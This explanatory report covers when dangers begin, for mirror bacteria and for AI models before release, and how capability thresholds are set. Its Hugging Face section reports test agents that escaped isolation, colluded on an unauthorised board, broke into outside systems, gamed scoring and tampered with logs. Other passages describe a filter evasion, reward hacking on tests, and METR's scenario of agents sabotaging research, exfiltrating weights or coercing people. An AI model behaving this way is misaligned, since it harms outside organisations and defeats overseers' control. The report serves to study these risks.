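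Some of this can be tested safely. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients, which would be as mismatched to them as ordinary nutrients are to mirror bacteria. If the ordinary bacteria grew poorly even after they had time to adapt, that would be reassuring. But *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by the organisers of a recent meeting in Singapore, notes that nobody could confirm some of the worst predictions, such as unchecked spread through the environment, without making the organism. So people have to decide whether to allow its creation before they have that evidence.

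Adamala and colleagues would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to make mirror life. This is a stricter standard than most research has to meet, but they foresee little benefit from the bacteria, because there are other ways to make the useful molecules. If the warning is wrong, following it means giving up little, provided that the restrictions cover only the bacteria themselves.

### How far away it is

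In 2024 Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments. Two of them have since estimated 10 to 30 years, and *The Scientist* reports the same range and a cost of about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove hard.

Sceptics think even these dates may be too early. *Mirror of the unknown* is by a researcher whose group makes mirror-image molecules. The group took nearly four years to make a fragment of one mirror protein. It has been trying since 2016 to make a much simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, and is still years from finishing. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components, and scientists have not yet characterised many of them. In 2025 no one could build even an ordinary self-replicating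 cell from its parts.

That gap has since narrowed. The Straits Times reports that earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living components, and that it copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. The work was unrelated to mirror life, and the article doesn't count the cell as alive. The article also cites a January essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model, more capable than any at the time, could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

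The objection about feasibility concerns when the danger would begin, so someone could accept all of it and still think the first mirror bacterium would be a disaster. But the objection makes hasty restrictions on related research harder to justify. At the National Academies workshop, the law professor Alta Charo recalled that the US government's worldwide threat assessment listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction in 2016, and that later editions eventually dropped it.

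### Where cost would still matter

If the first mirror bacterium escaped and spread across the world, a cheaper second one would make little difference. Suppose the first has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. A second with the same chance adds only nine percentage points, because it matters only in the 10 per cent of cases where the first didn't spread. But if each has a 5 per cent chance, the second nearly doubles the total, to 9.75 per cent. So the number of mirror bacteria stops mattering only if the first is very likely to escape and spread.

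These calculations treat the two chances as independent. But whether mirror bacteria can thrive in the wild depends partly on facts of nature that are the same for every laboratory, as with Teller's question about the atmosphere. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they can, and that if they can, each project has a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous release. One project then carries a 5 per cent risk and ten carry about 33 per cent, but the risk can't exceed 50 per cent however many projects there are. In reality some strains would be hardier than others, so if a weak one escaped and did no harm, that wouldn't show that the rest were safe.

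More projects mean more chances of an accident, but cost probably matters most for deliberate use. A careful laboratory might keep a weakened strain contained for decades, but Adamala and colleagues warn that others could then repeat the work or remove the safeguards comparatively easily. At half a billion dollars, they would mostly be states and very rich organisations. If the price fell to what a small group could afford, the accumulating risk N·p would begin to matter as well as the one-off risk.

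Some people who could make mirror bacteria might not want to avoid a catastrophe, or might not believe that one was likely. RAND, a US policy research organisation, published a strategy in July 2026 that considers who might try to make them. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, some might reject the scientific concerns, others might think they could control the risks, and others might want a weapon they believed they could control.

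Cost also affects when mirror bacteria are first made. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects further progress to make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so a wider range of people might attempt it. With more groups trying, the first success would probably come sooner, and perhaps in a less careful laboratory.

### Where to draw the line

*Mirror Life* (RAND, 2026) argues that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing harms as they appear doesn't work for mirror bacteria. Anyone who wants to prevent the first one from being made has to act on the technical steps that must come before it.

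Adamala and colleagues recommend banning research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and they say funders should refuse to pay for it. They would also ban the production of a complete mirror genome, or of a full set of the proteins that a mirror cell would need. They suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of the mirror-image building blocks of DNA and RNA. They want no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs or other research, and they think most work on ordinary synthetic cells should continue.

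The mirror ribosome is the hardest case. Andrew Ellington, a participant in the National Academies workshop, suggested that creating one might be a red line, since it might lead to self-replication. Another participant, Joel Schneider, thought that large technical hurdles might remain even then. According to *Mirror of the unknown*, stopping short of a mirror ribosome would mean forgoing a tool that would probably speed up drug discovery a great deal, because it could produce mirror-image drug candidates in large numbers. Dozens of mirror-image molecules are already in development as possible treatments for cancer, infections and other diseases.

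It is also unclear how much warning the ribosome would give. Governments would have time to respond if the remaining steps took another ten years, but might not if they took one. RAND's researchers think there are few reliable early warning signs of any kind. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that existing public-health tools might not detect a mirror organism, so an escape might also be hard to notice. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes a test that uses light to distinguish mirror life from ordinary life.

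### What governments and scientists have decided

Scientists agree much more about mirror bacteria than about their precursors. According to the encyclopedia article *Mirror-image life*, 96 biotechnology experts signed a statement supporting the 2024 article's conclusions, and most attendees of the first international conference on mirror life agreed that nobody should create it. An expert roundtable at the UK Government Office for Science recommended preventing the development of replicating mirror organisms. Germany's biological safety commission called for a broad debate and wanted applied research on mirror molecules to continue.

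The National Academies workshop reached no consensus and wasn't meant to. It was requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisory committee includes eleven of the Science article's authors. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, notes that much of the recent campaign about the risk has links to philanthropies concerned with existential risk, while mainstream public funders supported the early research. These links are a reason to want more independent assessments, but they don't show whether the biology is right.

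UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Charo pointed out at the workshop that nobody has a way to enforce it. She also thinks a moratorium without criteria for ending it is really a prohibition. Adamala and colleagues do give a condition, which is compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, but they don't specify what evidence would be enough.

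The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, is the firmest step so far. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, and a footnote includes creating mirror organisms in this category. Purely computational research is still allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. Institutions that receive no federal money don't have to comply, but the government strongly encourages them to adopt equivalent oversight. According to another footnote, stopping all such research by US organisations would take further legislation.

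When scientists met in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026, there was still no binding global ban. Writing in The Straits Times, the organisers reported no consensus on how far short of a mirror organism research should stop. They proposed increasing scrutiny as research begins to combine the capabilities such an organism would need. They also noted that many existing restrictions don't cover privately funded work. Few private backers could fund a half-billion-dollar project, but more could if the cost fell.

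## When an AI system is dangerous before it is released

A mirror bacterium would be dangerous in the laboratory that made it, before anyone used or sold it. Some researchers think the same is true of powerful AI models, although developers have mostly tested for danger just before a public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing then is too late. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares the practice to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. Those tests come before sale because the main risk is to customers, who aren't exposed until then. But a powerful model can harm people who have never used it, even before its developer releases it. METR therefore wants developers to take strong security measures early, as laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have to.

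An AI model is invented roughly when its training ends, although developers can run partly trained versions before then. They may release the finished model months later, or never. Someone who watches only for releases could therefore miss the start of some dangers.

### What could go wrong inside the company

Theft is the simplest case. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the file and has the hardware can run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR points out that this makes training harder to undo than release. A developer can end the risks from public or internal use by stopping that use, but somebody could still steal the weights of a model that nobody runs. The risk of theft is a state risk because it begins with training and lasts as long as the developer keeps the weights.

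The theft of a model's weights probably does less damage as the model ages. If rivals need a year to train an equally capable model, a thief who takes the weights on the first day gains a year's lead, while one who takes them after eleven months gains only a month. The danger from theft is therefore greatest while a model is new and well ahead of the others, which may be before its release.

METR worries that some employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, which they could do without stealing it. In an extreme case, a company's leaders could use a secret model to gain power that nobody outside could check. Secrecy can also do harm in smaller ways. METR gives the example of image generators without filters or watermarks, which can make photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know that such generators exist are easier to fool because they have less reason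 to suspect the pictures.

People could lose control of an AI system without anyone acting maliciously. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, might pursue goals its developers never intended. METR thinks such an agent could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it, and that these risks could arise even during training. Keeping the model from the public would do little to reduce them. As with the "state of vulnerability" mentioned earlier, the danger begins when a capable enough model first runs with enough access. That could be years after the first AI agent was built but before that model is released.

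Developers also use their models to help build the next ones. A model with unintended goals could pass them on to its successor or weaken the tests meant to detect them. Even a model that follows instructions could make later dangers arrive sooner by speeding up research.

METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and build only models that their safety measures can handle. It also recommends that they secure the weights, monitor how staff and agents use the models, protect whistleblowers and publish how they make these decisions. METR still wants developers to test before release, because that testing can prevent harm by outside users.

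Delaying release can make matters worse if it is the only precaution. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless developers also delay development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. During a delay, the company still has the weights and can use the model for its own research, while outsiders have little chance to find its faults or prepare for its effects. But a delay also keeps the model from malicious customers, so whether it helps overall depends on which risk is larger.

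### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's 2025 argument was about what could happen. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table lists the main events of that summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour behind the break-in first appears in OpenAI's research environment |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
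| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and says so publicly |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports pauses of its own |
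| 20 September | An agent in an OpenAI training run gets past limits on internet access |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a broader pause |

While OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was "a highly capable, internal-only research model", which no customer could use.

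Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

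Wijk and his colleagues concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They do not seem to have been after Hugging Face's data for its own sake. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, says the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

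Sotos's model of many dangerous actors assumes that they are independent. But these 1,200 agents shared information and methods, so they were more like one actor with a very large staff than like separate actors.

OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company found out only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked. CyberScoop's August 2026 report on OpenAI says the behaviour emerged more than two months before the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The agents had also entered other outside systems. A weekly commentary, *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, reports a still earlier "Wiki Incident" that OpenAI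 had decided not to disclose.

OpenAI's safeguards were better where the public used its models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the agents' actions as unsafe. This supports METR's complaint that developers concentrate their safeguards on release, and suggests that existing methods could have caught the problem, although OpenAI was assessing its own guardrails.

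The independent investigation can't show how often such things happen. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI limited it to the period from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the two months in which the behaviour developed. In its first statement on the incident (2026), OpenAI says it was also working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models did and whom they affected.

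Anthropic's case was smaller. Anadolu Agency reported that three of the company's models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Because Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, the case is weaker evidence that models can defeat good safeguards, but still evidence that testing a model can harm people outside the company.

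### How much the incidents prove

The break-in at another company shows that a model can cause real harm before its release, but it was very far from a catastrophe. The agents were trying to do well in a test, and nothing in the investigators' conclusions suggests that they were trying to take over anything larger or could have.

People who have studied the break-in disagree about what it means for more capable models. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators and published in Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A commentary from the University of Sydney describes it as a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI, not a sign of an emerging superintelligence. According to the commentary, the models were simply looking for the easiest way to pass the test and got out through a flaw in the test environment.

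Both accounts put the start of the danger before release, but they differ on whether better isolation would be enough to prevent it. It should be if poor security was the whole problem. But if the models will take any route to a high score, the problem may return wherever the isolation has a gap, and more capable models will find more gaps. The two explanations are compatible, just as an escape from a biological laboratory takes both a dangerous organism and a leak. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI blamed alignment, the match between what a model does and what its developers want, as much as security.

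The incidents also complicate METR's advice to test earlier. OpenAI's models were running under reduced safeguards, and a developer has some reason to reduce them for a test, because a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about how well it could. A capable model is therefore least restrained while it is being tested. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, concludes that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes him as saying that a smart misaligned model will already do harm in training or internal tests. For this reason, some evaluators want outside testing during training. Testing earlier will only help if the containment is ready by then, so a developer needs to decide how to contain a model before knowing exactly what the model can do.

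The pauses that followed applied mainly to training and testing. OpenAI stopped some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted cyber tests by outside organisations. These measures would make little sense if the danger began only when customers got access.

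The September incident is closer to METR's warning about training itself. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Contacting a chatbot is a trivial harm, but it happened during training, so a test just before release could not have prevented it.

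### Models that help to build their successors

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. The estimate relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models, so it needs an outside check. Anthropic has also found no sustained twofold acceleration.

These two findings can both be true because AI can do a large share of the work and still speed up the whole only modestly. Suppose AI eliminates 26 days of work from a 100-day project and the rest goes no faster. The project now takes 74 days, which is about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to eliminate half of the original time. In reality, Claude's share of the work still takes time, and Claude may also speed up work that people lead, so 1.35 is not an estimate of the actual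 acceleration.

Whether the gains build on themselves is a separate matter. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) conclude that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. An invented example shows what it would take. Let an improvement raise the speed of research by g, and let the better models that result raise it by a further fraction f of that gain, and so on. The total gain is

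g + f·g + f²·g + … = g / (1 − f)

as long as f is below 1. With g at 10 per cent, the total is 20 per cent if f is 0.5 and 100 per cent if f is 0.9. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, so in practice the acceleration would continue until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it. The total grows very quickly as f approaches 1. If f rises slowly, people should therefore see research speed up noticeably before the loop sustains itself, but if one new method raises f from 0.5 to 1.1, they may see very little beforehand.

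*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes a stricter test: AI systems would break with the normal course of technology if they materially improved their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. Claude's work doesn't meet this test because people supervise it.

Sabotage could become a danger sooner than runaway acceleration, because it needs only a misaligned model with access to important research, while runaway acceleration needs a strong feedback loop. A model that leads a quarter of a company's research probably has a good deal of access, even if the research is no faster than before. How dangerous this is depends on how closely supervisors check the model's work, which can't be inferred from even an accurate measurement of its share of the research.

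### The case for watching adoption instead

In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay of April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They restate the case in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long chain of causes separates a more capable model from any effect on society. They conclude that the speed of development matters less than many people think, and that policy should concentrate on deployment.

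The guide divides the chain into four stages. Researchers improve the model, companies turn it into products, users learn to use them, and organisations and laws then adapt. Each stage has its own maximum speed. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried one. Use rose sharply once the software began choosing the model automatically. Institutions can be much slower to adapt. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology.

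Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so most news about capabilities, whether disappointing or impressive, shouldn't change anyone's mind about their argument. An effect that skipped the later stages could be evidence against it.

They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent, was surprised that they had hardly discussed such AI. They replied that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, so a better technical design wouldn't remove them. Before Anthropic published its figures, they also thought that researchers were nowhere close to building such AI.

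The dispute is partly about how far AI could surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, a misaligned model would have fewer ways to outwit the people around it. Alexander answered that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes more from tools, including AI, than from biology. That reply works best for people with equally good AI, which outsiders may lack when a company keeps its best model to itself.

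Their separate argument about safety is that people can control AI systems even without aligning them, and that this isn't especially hard. They say a reader can consistently accept their view of the economy and reject their view of safety. The journalist Derek Thompson does roughly that in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agrees that AI's effects on jobs have so far been slow, but he thinks it is abnormal as a source of risk, because models develop capabilities that even their developers don't foresee.

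Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026, saying that their argument about misuse had never rested on slow adoption. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to do harm, so misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. They think it is futile to rely on keeping the technology from rivals, because rivals, especially states, can match the most capable models within months. They would rather strengthen defences throughout society, but they accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

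In another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is logically right, but it has limited force against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones and only want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

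### Which risks each argument covers

The two sides are often talking about different risks. For each risk, the table lists what must be true for the danger to stay small until a model is widely used.

| Risk | Does it need wide adoption? | What would keep it small before then |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs | Yes | Slow adoption |
| Misuse by outsiders | No | Good defences, or no access to the model |
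| Theft of the weights | No | Security at the company |
| Loss of control inside the company | No | Effective control of the agents |
| Runaway AI research | No | Weak feedback, or obstacles outside the model |

Slow adoption covers only the first row. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control matters more for the fourth, and the break-in at Hugging Face is the most relevant evidence so far. It partly supports their claim, because guardrails that OpenAI already had would apparently have caught the agents. But OpenAI wasn't using those guardrails where the agents were running. So control may well be technically easy and still fail, because companies don't always use the controls they have.

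They could reply that a test is a kind of deployment, since OpenAI had given the agents a task and the computers to do it on. The claim that risk arises only at deployment could then still be true, but it would be much less reassuring. They argue that there is time to respond because many steps separate a capability from its effects. In July, the agents went from first cheating to reaching another company's systems within days, without any customer buying anything or any institution changing.

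*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* takes a middle position. It would leave most uses of AI, such as coding assistants and customer service, to ordinary standards, audits and liability law, and reserve measures such as capability thresholds and staged deployment for extreme cases. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can combine their view with that of *AI 2027* without contradiction, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. But a person can consistently use one account for jobs and another for loss of control inside a laboratory, because the causes are different.

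The difference also affects which rules are easiest to justify. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of "extraordinary" interventions, meaning those that respond to harms nobody has yet seen, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypass the normal process of government. A ban on releasing a model meets the second criterion because it restricts a company and all its honest customers in order to stop a few criminals. A rule on how companies must contain their own agents is much easier to justify, because the companies run the agents themselves and the events of July 2026 showed that harm is possible. The rule would still be precautionary about anything much worse than a break-in, and it could still bypass normal government if a president imposed it by emergency order.

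## Setting a performance threshold

A rule on how companies must contain dangerous AI models works only if somebody can tell which models are dangerous. That requires a performance threshold, and setting one involves five decisions: what harm to prevent, who might cause it, what ability those people lack today, what measurable proxy to use for that ability, and how reliably the technology must perform before it counts. AI developers have published many of these decisions in safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities.

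### From a harm to a pass mark

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as killing or seriously injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

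A High model needs its main safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. So OpenAI assumes that the danger from a High model comes mostly from people using it, and that a Critical model may be dangerous while it is still being developed.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The fixed year matters because if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, a series of small improvements might add up to a large one without ever counting as meaningful help.

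OpenAI thinks one of the main things novices lack is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. It uses four written tests as a stand-in for that skill. On three of them, the pass mark is roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80 per cent of other experts. On the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, the pass mark is the score experts get as a group when their most common answer to each question counts as the group's answer. The results below are for GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

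| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Troubleshooting of published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused many of the tacit-knowledge questions, so its ordinary score was below the pass mark. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate, because a model that refuses may still know the answer. This raises the number of tests Astra passes from two to three out of four. The pass marks are also rather uncertain. The 36.4 per cent mark comes from 12 experts, so the best two or three largely determine it.

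As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, and it accepts that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. A written test can't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, so researchers have also run a laboratory trial with novices.

The pass marks for the Critical level are even less certain. OpenAI uses four prediction tasks, such as predicting how a change to a protein affects what it does. It set three of the marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting them is difficult. Astra missed all four marks.

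Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, defines CB-1 as a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and did the same with Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It holds the same judgment "with some uncertainty" for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can reach directly.

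### Choosing the wrong obstacle

The missing ability is probably the hardest of the five things to specify, and Anthropic has revised its description of it. Its CB-2 threshold used to cover help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that under version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches CB-2 only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

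In a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the threshold is now strictly harder to reach, since no other kind of help counts. The change may have decided at least one case. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but also that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That ability might well have met the threshold under the old wording.

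The narrower definition is easier to test against because it names a specific obstacle. It also makes sense if, as Anthropic believes, a lack of rare expertise is what holds back novel weapons, because help with everything else then won't produce one. But if Anthropic is wrong about this, a model could remove the obstacles that matter and still be below CB-2.

### How often does it have to work?

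METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of 4 hours 49 minutes, and an 80 per cent chance of completing one of 27 minutes. The model would therefore have been well past a threshold of two-hour tasks if the required success rate were 50 per cent, but far short of it at 80 per cent.

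METR derives both figures from a logistic curve, which has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k·ln(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 289 minutes, the 80 per cent figure implies that k is about 0.58. Extending the same curve gives a task length of about 7 minutes for 90 per cent success and about 7 seconds for 99 per cent. The last figure is too far from the measurements to be taken literally, but someone who needs near-perfect reliability has to wait much longer than someone who can tolerate failures.

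If the task lengths that models can manage at 50 and 80 per cent success both doubled every four months, models would reach 80 per cent success on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes about 14 months after reaching 50 per cent. Which date counted as crossing the threshold would depend on who was using the technology and for what.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, raises the same problem. In April 2026 Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Whether a 30 per cent success rate counts as being able to carry out the attack depends on whether the attacker can retry. It surely counts for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, because the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 66 per cent after three attempts and 97 per cent after ten. If defenders would shut the attacker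 out after one failure, the chance stays at 30 per cent, at least against that target. Retries also help less if the failures have a common cause, such as a defence that the model can't get past.

A threshold can take this into account. If an attacker can afford n attempts and the defender will tolerate an overall chance c that one of them works, the success rate per attempt has to stay below

r = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

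If c, the chance of at least one success, is set at 10 per cent, then r, the success rate a model needs per attempt, is 10 per cent for a single attempt and about 1 per cent for ten independent attempts. When attempts are cheap, a user can make many of them, so even a very unreliable model can be over the threshold.

With few attempts, though, it is much easier to show that a model has crossed a low threshold than that it hasn't. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A model that failed all ten times might still have a true rate of about a quarter. To be equally confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

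Most of the developers' definitions don't specify a success rate. One exception is OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which a model can reach by cutting the time for a major advance to a fifth of what it took in 2024 "sustainably for several months". The sustained period rules out a lucky burst of progress, but it also means nobody could confirm that a model had reached the level until months after the speedup began. OpenAI labels this a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist.

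### Was Astra really over the line?

Cybersecurity was the first area in which OpenAI found that a model had crossed the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown software flaws of all levels of severity and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

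OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the finding on 1 September. The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but weren't allowed to give it any ideas. Astra's task was to break into a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. It had a working browser attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The operating system took it less than 12 hours.

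Results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory that also tested Astra, are more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. Some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. In a separate test, it solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59 per cent.

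A strict reader of the definition could therefore argue that Astra hadn't reached Critical. OpenAI's own tests covered only two systems, rather than "many", and the outside testers' best-defended targets withstood the attacks. However, the second way of reaching the threshold requires only a new kind of attack on hardened targets, and any test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better set-up or more time might reveal more. OpenAI's finding seems reasonable, but another company could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same wording and results. This is a weakness in the threshold, even though OpenAI erred on the side of caution.

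In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it says also meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). Terra costs a tenth as much as Astra per token (a chunk of text that a model processes), so it is also relevant to the affordability threshold.

A capability threshold also doesn't measure whether a model will stay within its instructions. OpenAI now has separate requirements for that. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and then to release. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

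### Tests that wear out

A test stops being useful as a stand-in once every new model gets close to full marks. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise, a kind of hacking contest, in August 2025, and that another OpenAI model scored 76 per cent three months later. By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, it had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because models had saturated it. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on Mythos Preview, reports that the model saturated many of them and that Anthropic now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

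A saturated test can still show that a model has passed the level the test was built for, but not by how much. That is a problem if a higher threshold comes next and the test for it isn't ready.

Tests can also be unreliable well before they saturate. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because the model had seen some old flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. In a biology test that OpenAI has retired, early versions of a model used a label the testers had left in the software to work out how many correct answers each question had.

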